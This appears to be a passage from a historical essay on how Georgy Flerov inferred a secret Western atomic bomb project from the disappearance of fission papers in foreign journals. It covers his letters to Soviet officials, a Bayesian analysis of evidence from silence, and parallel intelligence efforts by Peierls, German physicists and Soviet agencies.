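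Flerov cannot have reached Voronezh before January 1942, and he made this search before his April letter to Stalin, if he remembered the order correctly. Even if he didn't, he could not have gone much later. According to *History of the Voronezh State University Area Research Library in 1942-1943*, part of Russia's official catalogue of cultural property lost in the war, German forces occupied the western districts of the region in July. They blew up the university's main building when they retreated.

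Flerov's recollection does not include the dates of the issues he read, and the claim that there were no fission papers at all depends on those dates. The *Physical Review* had printed the Westinghouse paper on splitting uranium with gamma rays in January 1941, so either he was describing later issues or he missed it. By "the latest journals" he probably meant issues from some point in 1941 onwards.

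Some versions of the story give a more personal reason for the search. In these, Flerov and Petrzhak were candidates for a Stalin Prize, and Flerov went to the library to check a reviewer's objection that foreign physicists had ignored their discovery. He may well have cared about a prize, but his account of Voronezh does not mention one. The two men did receive a Stalin Prize for spontaneous fission in 1946, which does not rule out an earlier nomination. But Flerov hardly needed a nomination to make him look, since any physicist who had published a surprising result would want to know what others made of it.

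### What was missing

Accounts of the search mix together three observations, the broadest of which is that papers on fission had disappeared. Flerov knew well which questions had still been open in 1940. He and a colleague, L. I. Rusinov, had tried and failed to start a chain reaction in uranium, but their experiments helped to determine how many neutrons each fission releases. He would have expected somebody abroad to publish better measurements of the same quantities.

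Flerov also looked for responses to one of his own papers. Its result had contradicted the leading theory of fission, which gave other physicists a reason to check it. Yet a year and a half later he could find no confirmation, correction or even passing reference.

This second observation seems to have impressed other Soviet physicists as well. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, said that the complete lack of an American response to the discovery was one of the things that convinced the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The American physicist Herbert York recorded the remark in a book on the hydrogen bomb, and Ptak reproduces it. Ptak suggests that the American authorities deliberately ignored the paper to avoid giving themselves away, and that they did not want to share anything with a country that had signed a pact with Hitler. A simpler explanation is that nobody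 had to order physicists to ignore the paper, because those best able to test it were either withholding their work on uranium or busy with other war research.

Scientific Russia's *georgij flerov*, a popular biographical sketch, adds that Flerov found no new articles by the physicists who had worked on nuclear problems. If they had simply lost interest in fission, their names should have appeared on papers about something else. Flerov had cited a letter by Otto Frisch in 1940, for example, and by then Frisch was in Britain working out how to make a bomb and publishing nothing about it. Flerov's own account of Voronezh, as the JINR museum's lecture quotes it, mentions the missing papers and the missing response but not the missing authors. He could easily have noticed their absence, since he was leafing through the same journals, but this observation has weaker support than the other two.

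### The bomb in the letter to Kurchatov

Flerov also wrote at length to Kurchatov, his former head of department, who had switched to protecting ships from mines. He enclosed pages of calculations meant to show that a chain reaction with fast neutrons was possible, along with a sketch of an experimental bomb. He wanted Kurchatov to come back to nuclear physics. In a letter to a friend, which the National Museum quotes, he said he hoped to help along "the return of the 'prodigal son'".

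Sources disagree about when he sent the letter. The National Museum dates it to 1942. A magazine review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the best-known Western history of the Soviet project, puts Flerov's bomb design in December 1941. Flerov's own memory supports the earlier date for the drawing. He liked to say that in 1941 a cadet at the air force academy had drawn the design of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and he was himself a cadet until the end of that year. He may have made the sketch around the time of the Kazan talk and posted it a little later, which would reconcile the two dates.

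The design was a gun type, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of fissile material into another. Each piece is below the critical size, but together they exceed it.

Flerov understood the essentials of a bomb. It had to use fast neutrons, keep its material in separate pieces until the moment of use, and then bring them together quickly. The Americans built the Hiroshima bomb on the same principle, using uranium-235. His boast was therefore fair about the method of assembly, but a sketch of the method was still far from a weapon, and in 1941 no Soviet laboratory could separate uranium-235 in quantity.

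The gun also has a weakness. Spontaneous fission, the process Flerov had discovered, supplies stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction while the pieces are still coming together. A piece moving at 300 metres per second takes a thousandth of a second to cover thirty centimetres, whereas a chain reaction with fast neutrons can run its course in about a millionth of a second. If the reaction starts too early, the bomb breaks apart with only a small part of its energy released.

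In uranium this problem is small enough for a designer to tolerate. The half-life that Petrzhak and Flerov published, about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, implies that a kilogram of natural uranium undergoes roughly 1.4 spontaneous fissions per second. Fifty kilograms would undergo about seventy, so the chance of one in any given millisecond is about seven per cent.

Plutonium is much worse. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked out the case for a uranium bomb with Frisch in 1940, discussed the problem in his review of Holloway's book for *The New York Review of Books* (1995). He wrote that Kurchatov learned from secret information out of Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, that plutonium had a high rate of spontaneous fission. A plutonium bomb therefore had to work by implosion, in which explosives surrounding the core compress it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was of this kind and was not based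 on Flerov's gun. Flerov could not have foreseen the difficulty in 1941, because the Berkeley letters announcing the new element were still unprinted in the files of the *Physical Review*.

Kurchatov later confirmed that he had received the letter, but Flerov got no answer at the time. According to Dyakov and Gurevich, Kurchatov used the sketch in one of his first reports to the government after he took charge of Laboratory No. 2, the new centre of Soviet bomb research, in 1943.

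### Letters to the government

The JINR museum's lecture dates Flerov's first letter to Stalin to November 1941, before his trip to Kazan and possibly before he wrote to his institute. The lecturer describes the letter as more intuitive than informative and says it produced no result. No part of the letter survives, so the description of its contents is hard to check. If the date is correct, Flerov could not have been writing about what he found in the libraries of Kazan and Voronezh, because he had not yet been to either.

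He also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science under the State Defence Committee (GKO), the body headed by Stalin that ran the war effort. Flerov conceded that the war was being decided on the battlefields, but argued that scientists were developing weapons in laboratories and that the first state to build a nuclear bomb would be able to "dictate its terms to the world". He called the interruption of Soviet research a mistake and asked the government to restart it on a larger scale than before the war.

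Histories usually date the Kaftanov letter to 1942. In it, Flerov complains of half a year of idleness. Soviet nuclear research had stopped at the end of June 1941, so he probably wrote it around the turn of the year or soon after, though he may have rounded the figure.

Kaftanov confirmed that he had received a letter, which makes him the only senior official known to have received Flerov's case. He was also better placed to understand it than Flerov could have known. Before the war he had been in charge of Soviet higher education, and during the Soviet Union's brief friendship with Germany he visited Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin, where fission had been discovered. Dyakov and Gurevich take this from Holloway, who relied on Kaftanov's memoirs. Goncharov and Ryabev (2001), in *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*, cite a memoir by Kaftanov that a popular science magazine printed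 in 1985. Because it was printed more than forty years after the event, it is better evidence that he received a letter than of what he thought when he read it.

Flerov sent another of the letters to Stalin's secretary, presumably hoping that he would raise the matter with Stalin. Nobody has shown that the secretary received the letter or passed anything on.

In April 1942 Flerov wrote his famous letter to Stalin, arguing that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own nuclear research. He was now accusing Soviet scientists of neglect as well as warning about foreign ones. According to the National Museum, he wrote that a bomb developed in the West would have such huge consequences that "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. He asked only for a meeting on nuclear research, which would have given him another chance to make the case that had failed in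 Kazan.

No one knows whether Stalin read the April letter. According to the JINR museum's lecture, the originals of Flerov's letters to Stalin have not survived, while Dyakov and Gurevich say only that the fate of his letters to the government is unclear. They add that his proposals are well known because he also set them out in letters and reports to Kurchatov and Ioffe. Historians have no received copy of the April letter bearing an official's stamp or comment, which would be the obvious evidence that it reached Stalin's desk.

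Flerov wrote the April letter without carbon paper, and only a draft remains. It shows what he meant to say but may differ from what he sent. In late 1988, at seventy-five, he reconstructed the text from memory. He gave the place of writing as Yoshkar-Ola, although he had left the academy there months before April 1942. He may have been thinking of his November 1941 letter, which he did write there. Where the draft and the reconstruction differ, the draft is more reliable.

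A biographical essay by Flerov's student Yuri Oganessian includes a telegram in which the defence ministry orders the air force academy to release "Private Flerov" to the Academy of Sciences. Flerov became an officer at the end of 1941, so the rank fits his Kazan trip better than his final return to science, unless a clerk used an old record.

### Which letter argued from silence

There is good evidence that Flerov noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He is famous for telling Stalin that this revealed a secret bomb project, but it is much less clear that he made this argument in his letter to Stalin.

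Flerov's own account presents the discovery as the reason for his whole campaign. After describing the Voronezh library, he says that he wrote to the leadership of the Academy, to the State Defence Committee and finally to Stalin, but he does not say which arguments he made in which letter. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* is no more specific, saying only that he sent his suspicions about secret foreign work to Kurchatov, Kaftanov and Stalin.

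In Peierls's summary of Holloway, Flerov concludes from the missing papers that there is a secret project, and becomes more determined. He then writes to Stalin, in a letter that Peierls describes as being about the urgent need for Soviet research. Neither that description nor the lines the National Museum quotes from the letter, about guilt and lost time, mention journals.

The letter to Kaftanov is a more likely place for the argument. Kaftanov was the official responsible for science and could judge what an absence of papers meant, and the known lines of the letter deal with a race between states. Flerov's list also puts the State Defence Committee before Stalin, though after the leadership of the Academy. But this is an inference from the order of events and the choice of reader. If the letter dates from around New Year, Flerov may have written it before he saw the Voronezh journals,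 when he could have drawn only on his hurried look round the library in Kazan.

It is therefore safest to credit the argument from silence to Flerov's campaign of early 1942. Kaftanov is the most likely first reader of it in the government. Flerov warned in his letter to Kaftanov that a nuclear state could dictate terms to the world, and he gave the warning about guilt in his letter to Stalin. Writers who attribute all of this to one document make the April letter sound more complete than the evidence allows.

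### The popular version

Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) tells the story as most people hear it. Flerov searches the journals in 1942, finds that nobody in England, the United States or Germany has published on fission for two years, and writes directly to Stalin, who promptly sets up a bomb programme. The outline is recognisable, but almost every detail needs correcting. The gap in publication had lasted less than two years, since Flerov's own report had appeared in the *Physical Review* in July 1940 and the Westinghouse paper six months later. The article also lists *Physical Review Letters*, which did not exist until 1958, among the journals he searched.

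Stalin did not order uranium work to resume until 28 September 1942, more than five months after the letter (Decree No. 2352, Wilson Center Digital Archive). By then, Soviet intelligence had supplied the government with other evidence.

Other versions describe the search as an accident. In Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, fresh foreign journals reach him "by some quirk of fate". This leaves out the most useful part of what he did. Flerov went to the library to look for particular things, and he knew the field well enough to be surprised when they were not there. Someone who picked up the same journals by chance would probably have noticed nothing.

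The same article dates his recall to 1943, as does the National Museum. Dyakov and Gurevich give exact, earlier dates. A government commission approved his recall on 5 June 1942 but released him only until the end of that year. Ioffe asked for a full discharge, and Flerov was back on the institute's staff on 20 August, more than a month before the decree.

Flerov's office in Dubna still looks as it did when he died in 1990, and a copy of the letter to Stalin lies on the desk. He kept no carbon copy in 1942, so the one on the desk probably comes from either the surviving draft or the version he wrote from memory two years before his death.

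## How strong the evidence from silence was

Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and by the time he wrote to Stalin he was right, but a correct conclusion can rest on weak evidence. The strength of his evidence depends on how likely he was to find the same gap in the journals if there had been no secret project.

### What a reader could expect to find

Most subjects are absent from physics journals most of the time, and nobody draws any conclusion from that. Even when a reader knows how often papers on a subject usually appear, their absence is evidence of a secret project only if it is more probable with such a project than without one. If a war would have stopped the papers anyway, their absence is not evidence of a project, however large the gap.

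A bibliography from William Stephens's 1948 book on fission, reproduced in JF Ptak Science Books' *Partial Bibliography on Nuclear Fission and Transuranic Elements* (2015), gives a rough baseline. Its main list has about 35 *Physical Review* items on fission and closely related subjects from 1940 and about 25 from 1941, but none from 1942 or 1943.

The silence therefore began later than Flerov's story suggests. The Westinghouse paper of January 1941 was far from the last, since eight items date from the second half of that year. About ten of the 1941 papers came from abroad, mostly from Copenhagen and Tokyo, but Fermi was a co-author of two of the American ones. Many leading American names were still appearing in the journals in 1940, although in some retellings Soviet physicists realised that year that they had disappeared.

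The totals, which fell by less than a third, also don't show what kind of work had disappeared. Judging by their titles, most of the 1941 papers deal with how far fission fragments travel, which elements they are, or whether gamma rays, protons or alpha particles can split uranium. No title mentions a new measurement of how many neutrons each fission releases, or of how many neutrons carbon absorbs.

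When he recalled finding nothing at all on fission, he must have meant the last issues he could get. The journal carried about two fission papers a month in 1941, so at that rate three months of issues should have contained about six. If papers arrive independently, the chance of finding none is e⁻⁶, or about one in four hundred. Even three months without a fission paper was therefore unlikely to be chance, but this calculation can't be used to determine the cause.

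### A worked example

To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose that a reader, before opening a journal, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the Americans have a secret bomb project. Suppose also that fission papers would go missing with a probability of 80 per cent if there is a project and 10 per cent if there isn't.

Imagine a thousand such situations. In a hundred of them there is a project, and papers go missing in eighty of those. In the other nine hundred there is no project, but papers go missing in ninety of those too. The reader who finds papers missing is in one of 170 situations, and 80 of the 170 contain a project:

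(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47 per cent

The fission papers are eight times as likely to disappear if there is a secret project as if there isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. This is fairly strong evidence, and it raises the probability of a project almost fivefold. It is still slightly more likely that there is no project, because a project was so improbable before the disappearance was taken into account.

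The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how often papers would go missing for innocent reasons, which is the number a distant reader is least able to estimate. The table assumes throughout a 0.8 probability that papers would go missing if there were a secret project, and varies the other assumptions.

| Probability of missing papers without a project | Likelihood ratio | Result from a prior of 10% | Result from a prior of 30% |
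|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40 | 82% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 47% | 77% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 18% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10% | 30% |

Physicists who agreed completely about what was missing from the journals could still reasonably disagree about whether there was a project, because they started from different priors. Badash and colleagues found that in 1939 everyone in the field knew a bomb was conceivable, but most nuclear physicists thought it so distant that the next generation would have to build it. For them, a prior of 10 per cent would have been generous. Flerov had spent months calculating how a bomb might work and had sketched one, so his prior was higher, though he was thinking of Germany.

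Flerov also had as evidence the lack of response to his own paper on spontaneous fission. Suppose this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 by itself. Multiplying the two ratios gives 32, which raises the probability of a project from 47 to about 78 per cent.

That step is valid only if the two observations are independent both when there is a project and when there isn't. They were probably far from independent, since secrecy or radar work would have stopped both the papers and the replies. Once Flerov knew the papers were missing, he should have expected no reply either. If the lack of a reply was then 95 per cent likely with a project and 80 per cent likely without one, the ratio is about 1.2 instead of 4, and the probability rises only from 47 to 51 per cent. If the missing papers guaranteed that there would be no reply, the probability would not rise at all.

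Slow publication is another reason to discount the missing reply. Stephens's bibliography includes three papers on spontaneous fission and the neutrons it emits, by Heinz Pose, Siegfried Flügge and others, in a German journal of 1943. German physicists were still publishing on fission, but they took about three years to print these papers. Flerov had waited only about a year and a half when he searched the journals in Voronezh. A lack of replies by then would have been disappointing but not very surprising, even without any secrecy.

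### Innocent reasons for the gap

General wartime censorship easily explains the British part of the silence. Weart describes how British scientists began withholding work of possible military interest in September 1939, so a reader in 1942 should have expected them to publish little, whether or not there was a bomb project. But the censorship was incomplete. The Royal Society printed a paper on splitting uranium and thorium with deuterons in 1941, and two more on deuterons and heavy elements in 1942.

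American journals were better evidence, because the United States was neutral until December 1941. But fission papers disappeared from them completely only around the time the country entered the war. If Flerov was reading issues from the autumn of 1941, he had a few months of complete silence from a neutral country, but issues from 1942 came from another country at war.

The move of physicists into radar and other military work is harder to rule out. It would have removed both papers and authors from the journals, so the disappearance of famous names does not distinguish a bomb project from any other large military project. At the physicists' meeting that TIME described in 1942, the number of papers was down by about two thirds. As a rough estimate, if fission papers had declined as much, the *Physical Review* would have carried about eight a year, or two every three months. The chance of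 finding none would then be about one in eight over three months, but less than one in a thousand over a year. War work could therefore explain a short gap of the kind Flerov probably saw, but not the two-year gap that followed, unless nuclear physicists had left their subject at a much higher rate than other physicists.

Delayed mail is easier to check as an explanation because it leaves whole issues missing from the shelf. Flerov described issues that had arrived but contained nothing on fission. Slow post would still have reduced the number of recent issues he could examine and shortened the time in which a reply could have reached him.

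Loss of interest was another possible explanation for the silence, but it fit the evidence poorly. Some readers had heard by early 1940 that fission would not lead to anything dramatic, as Harrington (1940) assured readers of *Scientific American* in *Don't Worry It Can't Happen*. But scientists who give up on a subject usually publish on another one, and they seldom leave its most important measurements unfinished. If Fermi had been publishing on cosmic rays in 1942, a reader would have had reason to think that he was bored with uranium. The absence of any papers by Fermi ruled out boredom but left secrecy and war work as possible explanations.

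Scientists sometimes keep their work secret only so that they can finish an experiment before a competitor hears about it. In January 1939, a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Halban in Paris to the physicist George Placzek, and Szilard learned that it read "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard took this to be ordinary scientific secrecy and decided that the experiments must concern fission. Joliot was indeed working on fission by then, but Weart points out that he had started only after Placzek left Paris, so the telegram may have been about something else.

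The best test would have been to compare fission with other work that needed the same people and equipment, such as the study of radioactivity in lighter elements. If papers had stopped across nuclear physics, war work or general censorship could explain it. If only the fission papers had stopped, somebody was probably singling them out. Flerov does not mention such a comparison in his recollections. He could have made one within fission research, because the *Physical Review* in 1941 still published harmless fission experiments but not chain reaction measurements. Radar work or slow mail could hardly explain that pattern. By 1942 the harmless papers had stopped too, so the silence was more complete but was less clear evidence of secrecy about a bomb.

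### A false alarm in 1940

In the United States, the silence began before the secret programme. The government had no bomb programme when Breit began writing to editors around June 1940. Until that month, Smyth records, the only official uranium body was Briggs's advisory committee, which met informally. Experiments that spring had neither proved nor disproved that a chain reaction was possible, and Smyth adds that most of the work up to February 1941 was measuring nuclear constants. Columbia's contract to develop Fermi and Szilard's reactor was worth $40,000. In December 1942, a report to the project's senior officials recommended asking Congress for at least $315 million.

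In the summer of 1940, American physicists were not reporting how neutrons behave in carbon. They kept quiet as a precaution, and would have done so whether or not their government ever paid for a bomb. A Soviet physicist who noticed this silence and told Stalin that the United States was building a bomb would have been wrong, even though he would have reasoned just as Flerov did later, from much the same kind of evidence.

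Withholding papers as a precaution weakens the inference because it makes silence likely even when there is no project. If the probability of missing papers without a project is 0.6 instead of 0.1, the likelihood ratio in the worked example falls to 1.3, and a prior of 10 per cent rises to only 13 per cent. Flerov could not have known what probability to use, since he had no way of learning about Szilard's campaign or Breit's committee.

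In Flerov's defence, the people who push for secrecy as a precaution tend also to push for bomb projects. Szilard wanted physicists to withhold their results for the same reason that he wanted the government to fund their work. Silence in 1940 was therefore a reasonable sign that a programme might follow, even though it was poor evidence that one already existed. A Soviet physicist who warned of a bomb programme that summer would have been wrong at the time but would have seemed right by 1942.

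British secrecy in 1940 did not necessarily mean that the work was urgent. In November, Blackett sent the Royal Society four short papers on uranium fission that secrecy had kept out of print. In his covering letter, quoted in The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007), he admitted, "I fear I forgot about them for some months". A reader abroad would have found the same gap in the journals whether a busy laboratory was using the papers or they had been forgotten.

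A reader can infer from a selective silence that somebody with influence over publication thinks the subject is sensitive. William Laurence, a science reporter, drew this conclusion on the front page of the *New York Times* in May 1940. According to Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Laurence wrote that scientists were reluctant to discuss uranium-235 because of what it might mean for the war in Europe. He was right about that, but he also reported that every German scientist in the field had orders to drop all other research and work on uranium, which was a great exaggeration.

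Flerov could not have learned from the journals' silence that a bomb worked or was close. He wrote his letter in April 1942, eight months before anyone achieved a chain reaction, so even the Americans did not yet know that a reactor would run. Physicists withhold papers in the same way whether they are hiding a promising idea, a failed experiment or a finished weapon. A government needs evidence about money, factories or people to tell these apart.

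### Peierls and the German lecture lists

While Flerov was looking for American physicists in the journals, Rudolf Peierls was looking for German ones. He had helped show that a uranium bomb was feasible, and he wanted to know whether Germany was building one. He described his methods in the American Institute of Physics interview *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*.

British intelligence had asked Peierls, through an intermediary, how it could find out what the Germans were doing. He suggested watching the movements of physicists who would probably be involved, and wrote a list that began with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist. British intelligence replied that Heisenberg was a peculiar name to mention, because he had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and there was no record of his ever leaving Britain. Peierls was horrified, and decided to gather intelligence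 himself from publications.

Each semester the *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, a German physics journal, printed a list of the physics lectures at every German university. Peierls thought the lists would be hard to fake, because people at a university would notice if a listed professor wasn't lecturing. The lists showed almost all German physicists in their normal places, teaching their normal subjects. A similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, and Peierls noted that atomic energy was not the only reason.

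Heisenberg was an exception, since he was not scheduled to lecture. A student in Leipzig, where Heisenberg was professor, published what was obviously a thesis on a topic that would have interested Heisenberg, but thanked his colleague Friedrich Hund instead. Heisenberg also gave a formal lecture (in Vienna, as Peierls remembered it) that contained nothing new. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was "up to something". He found more names in a journal of abstracts, where certain physicists, including Karl Wirtz, were summarising papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation. Overall, he had the impression of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

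Peierls read the evidence well. Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, describes a secret uranium project that the German army had run since September 1939. Heisenberg was travelling between Leipzig and Berlin to supervise reactor experiments, and Wirtz was conducting the ones in Berlin. Peierls had identified both men, who were central to the project, though he admitted that he had missed others.

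A reader who relied on the number of fission papers, as Flerov did, would have been misled about Germany, which had a secret project but allowed part of the science to be published. Stephens's bibliography lists more than twenty German and Austrian papers on fission and related subjects from 1942 and 1943, including work by Hahn and Strassmann on fission products and even on element 93, whose discovery had caused such alarm when the Americans published it. Continued publication is therefore weak evidence that a country has no secret project.

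Peierls did better partly because he was asking how large the German effort was. Journals can look normal during a small project, but a crash programme needs so many physicists that their absence is hard to conceal from their students. The lecture lists worked because most German physicists had stayed at their universities. For a country that had already moved its physicists into radar, he could not have told from their absences whether they were working on a bomb.

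### What German physicists made of the American silence

German physicists were well placed to notice the missing American papers because they had relied on foreign publications from the start of their project. According to Walker, Heisenberg's first reports on reactors, in the winter of 1939–40, drew on French and American experiments. In July 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker used published work to conclude that a reactor would produce plutonium and that the plutonium could serve as an explosive.

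At least one German scientist noticed the missing papers, though nobody recorded this until after Germany's defeat. In 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found a passage in which Otto Hahn remarks that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. Hahn's date was much too early, because the *Physical Review* printed dozens of fission papers after it. He also recalled one Russian paper on spontaneous fission, which Wellerstein thinks was probably Flerov's.

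Hahn seems to have drawn no conclusion from the silence during the war. He later wrote, in *Enrico Fermi and Uranium Fission*, that Western periodicals had stopped publishing on fission, and that he and Strassmann often talked about their fear of a bomb. They consoled themselves that it was probably at least twenty years away, and did not suspect Fermi's success. When Hahn heard about Hiroshima, he said that if the Americans really had a uranium bomb, they had been "very clever in keeping it secret".

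Hahn's low expectations explain much of this. If a reader starts with a 1 per cent probability that an American bomb project exists, the missing papers in the worked example raise it only to about 7 per cent. Germany was also at war with Britain, and later with the United States, so German readers had an ordinary explanation for enemy silence. If that lowers the likelihood ratio to 2, the probability rises only to about 2 per cent, which would prompt few people to write to their government.

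Heisenberg, who knew much more about the military side, also thought a wartime bomb unlikely. Gottstein (2016) writes in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that by 1941 Heisenberg had decided a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years, which put it beyond Germany's means during the war and probably beyond its enemies' too. He worried, though, that American industry might manage it if the war lasted long enough. Gottstein worked for years at Heisenberg's institute and writes in his defence, but Heisenberg's disbelief at Farm Hall fits this account.

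German physicists also had a high opinion of themselves. Throughout the Farm Hall transcripts, Wellerstein finds a belief that Germany was ahead in uranium research and that the Allies would want to buy its results after the war. Physicists who thought they were leading had little reason to ask what the Allies were hiding. Flerov, whose country had stopped its uranium research altogether, could easily believe that others were ahead.

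Once they knew about Hiroshima, the prisoners searched their memories for clues. Hahn said that papers sent by two American collaborators up to 1940 had shown him the Americans were interested. Weizsäcker remembered a letter from the same year in which an acquaintance mentioned separating isotopes with General Electric. Americans had written both the papers and the letter before the large American programme existed. Heisenberg recalled a more direct warning. In 1944 an official had told him that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. In one version of the story, Heisenberg had replied that such a bomb was impossible, and in another that it was entirely possible.

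Wellerstein warns against relying too much on these conversations. The German originals are lost, the men may have suspected that the British were listening, and some of them said very little. Kurt Diebner, who led a separate reactor group, hardly spoke about the subject. The transcripts show that several leading scientists saw no significance in the American silence, but they don't rule out that others in Germany did.

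Somebody in Germany was certainly curious about American atomic work by the end of the war. In February 1945 J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, reported questions that Berlin had sent to a radio station it believed its own agent was running freely. Berlin asked where the Americans were producing heavy water, which laboratories were handling large quantities of uranium, and how they protected their workers. It did not ask about isotope separation. By then the Americans were running industrial reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that used graphite instead of heavy water.

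## What the letter changed in Moscow

When Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, Soviet intelligence had had a British report on the atomic bomb for about six months. It covered how much uranium a bomb would need and how long one might take to build, which nobody could have learned from missing papers. Officials in Moscow had not acted on it. Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume only that September, after Flerov's letters, more intelligence and a captured German notebook had reached senior officials. Historians and veterans of the project still disagree about how much the letters mattered.

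### The British report

The British government set up the MAUD committee, a group of six physicists, in 1940 to check Frisch and Peierls's argument for a uranium bomb. *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), with the historian of the Soviet project, summarises the committee's conclusion in July 1941 that a bomb was possible with twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium and that Britain could produce that much in roughly two to three years. The committee's report reached Moscow in October.

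Soviet officers in London had already sent a warning. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, describes their message about a British meeting on 16 September 1941, where those present were told that a bomb could be ready in two years. He attributes the information to Donald Maclean, a diplomat and one of the Cambridge Five, a ring of Soviet agents in Britain. Holloway says that John Cairncross, another of the five, passed on the MAUD report. Cairncross is the more likely source for both, because he was private secretary to Lord Hankey, who chaired the September meeting.

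Holloway gives two reasons why nobody acted. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and a bomb three years away could not stop them. The report also went to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, who thought the Cambridge agents' material was suspiciously good. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria suspected a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive scientific dead end. Shamberg says that Stalin shared this suspicion and did not believe a bomb could be so powerful.

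The idea of an atomic bomb was public in Moscow that month. On 12 October Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best-known physicists, told a public anti-fascist rally that such bombs were still doubtful but very probably held great possibilities. *Атомная эра*, a Russian Academy of Sciences history based on the Academy's archive, includes the speech and adds that most leading specialists, including Kapitsa, expected any practical use to be far off.

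Beria's staff summarised the British material in a memorandum to Stalin dated 10 March 1942. They reported that the British military command considered the problem solved in principle and had a preliminary plan for a bomb factory, and they proposed measures to coordinate Soviet work. But Builo writes in *Тайна «атомной тетради»* (2018), citing a history by veterans of the Soviet project, that Beria doubted the information and sent the memorandum only on 6 October. Both dates can be right if he kept the finished text for seven months. Stalin would then have received it about a week after the decree that restarted uranium research, so it could not have prompted the decree, although Beria could have told him about the contents earlier.

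### Two more readers of the journals

Others in the Soviet Union besides Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped. In May 1942 the GRU, the army's intelligence service, separate from Beria's, asked the Academy of Sciences whether anyone could realistically put atomic energy to use. Vitaly Khlopin, the chairman of the Uranium Commission, replied that the Academy's institutes had suspended their work, partly because of the evacuation and partly because a military use during the war was very unlikely.

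Khlopin added that Western publications on the subject had almost ceased over the past year. He considered this the only reason to think that other countries saw the work as important and were doing it in secret. He drew the same inference as Flerov within about a month of Flerov's letter to Stalin. He may have done so independently, or he could have heard about Flerov's suspicions from colleagues in Kazan.

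Khlopin's reply is the best evidence of how much the missing papers alone could persuade a Soviet expert. He accepted that they pointed to secret work abroad, but still did not think the Soviet Union needed to do anything about it during the war. Flerov disagreed with him about the physics and believed that somebody could build a bomb soon enough to matter.

According to Shamberg, Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific and technical intelligence for Beria's service, also noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on uranium and concluded that the research had become secret because of its military importance. He asked Soviet officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out which laboratories were involved. If this is right, the silence also had an effect through espionage, since Kvasnikov learned from it what his agents should look for.

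The story needs some caution. Shamberg does not date Kvasnikov's request but places it before the London message of September 1941, when the *Physical Review* was still printing some fission papers. If well briefed, Kvasnikov could have noticed that the important measurements were missing, but he could hardly have found that fission papers had stopped appearing altogether. Shamberg's source is a book by Vladimir Chikov about Soviet agents, and Shamberg himself complains that some Russian publications of the 1990s presented spies as the fathers of the Soviet bomb.

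### The captured notebook

Another warning is supposed to have come from a German officer's notebook. Builo prints the account of Ilya Starinov, a colonel who specialised in mines and sabotage, from a letter Starinov sent to Builo's father for New Year 1975. On the night before 23 February 1942, Soviet troops raided a German garrison at Krivaya Kosa, on the northern shore of the Sea of Azov, and a sergeant-major named Repin brought back a notebook of formulas, graphs and diagrams. Starinov asked lecturers at Rostov University who knew German to read it, and then, on his commander's advice, gave it to Kaftanov's office in Moscow. Stepan Balezin, a chemist who worked for Kaftanov, decided that it contained realistic ideas about the military use of atomic energy.

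In his 1985 memoir, Kaftanov wrote instead that Ukrainian partisans took the notebook from an officer they had killed, and that Starinov delivered it in April 1942. Two men who handled the notebook agree that it existed and reached Kaftanov's office that spring, though both were writing more than thirty years later. The secret police reported on the raid four days after it happened and did not mention a notebook. Builo thinks Starinov kept it from them, which is possible, but there is still no known contemporary record of its capture.

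Nobody knows exactly what was in the notebook. According to press reports, it contained diagrams of nuclear reactions, calculations of an explosion and sketches of a reactor and a bomb. Vladimir Lota, a historian of Soviet intelligence, identifies its owner as Hans Vandervelde, a nuclear physicist, but Builo admits that nobody has explained why a nuclear physicist was at the front near Taganrog. Germany's uranium project was small and kept most of its people in laboratories, so the owner may have been an engineer or former student interested in fission.

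Builo calls the notebook the impulse for the Soviet bomb project. Starinov also thought the decision to build a bomb followed directly from it. But seven months passed between the raid and the decree, and in May, when the notebook had probably been in Moscow for weeks, Khlopin was still telling military intelligence that a bomb was unlikely. At most, the notebook gave Kaftanov a reason to worry about Germany, while the missing American papers and the MAUD report concerned the Allies.

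### Kaftanov, Ioffe and the decree

All three kinds of warning reached Kaftanov. He had Flerov's letter and, if he remembered correctly, the notebook. In August 1942 the GRU sent him its own material on foreign atomic research, three months after Khlopin had asked that any such information go to the Academy.

Kaftanov recalled that he then approached Abram Ioffe, Flerov's old director, and they signed a short letter to the State Defence Committee proposing a scientific centre for atomic weapons. According to the Academy's history, their letter was the basis of the September decree. The history's summary of Kaftanov's memoir gives Flerov's letter and the GRU's reports as what prompted Kaftanov to act. Builo, summarising the same memoir, names Flerov's letter and the notebook. Both summaries include Flerov's letter, which is the strongest evidence that his campaign had any effect.

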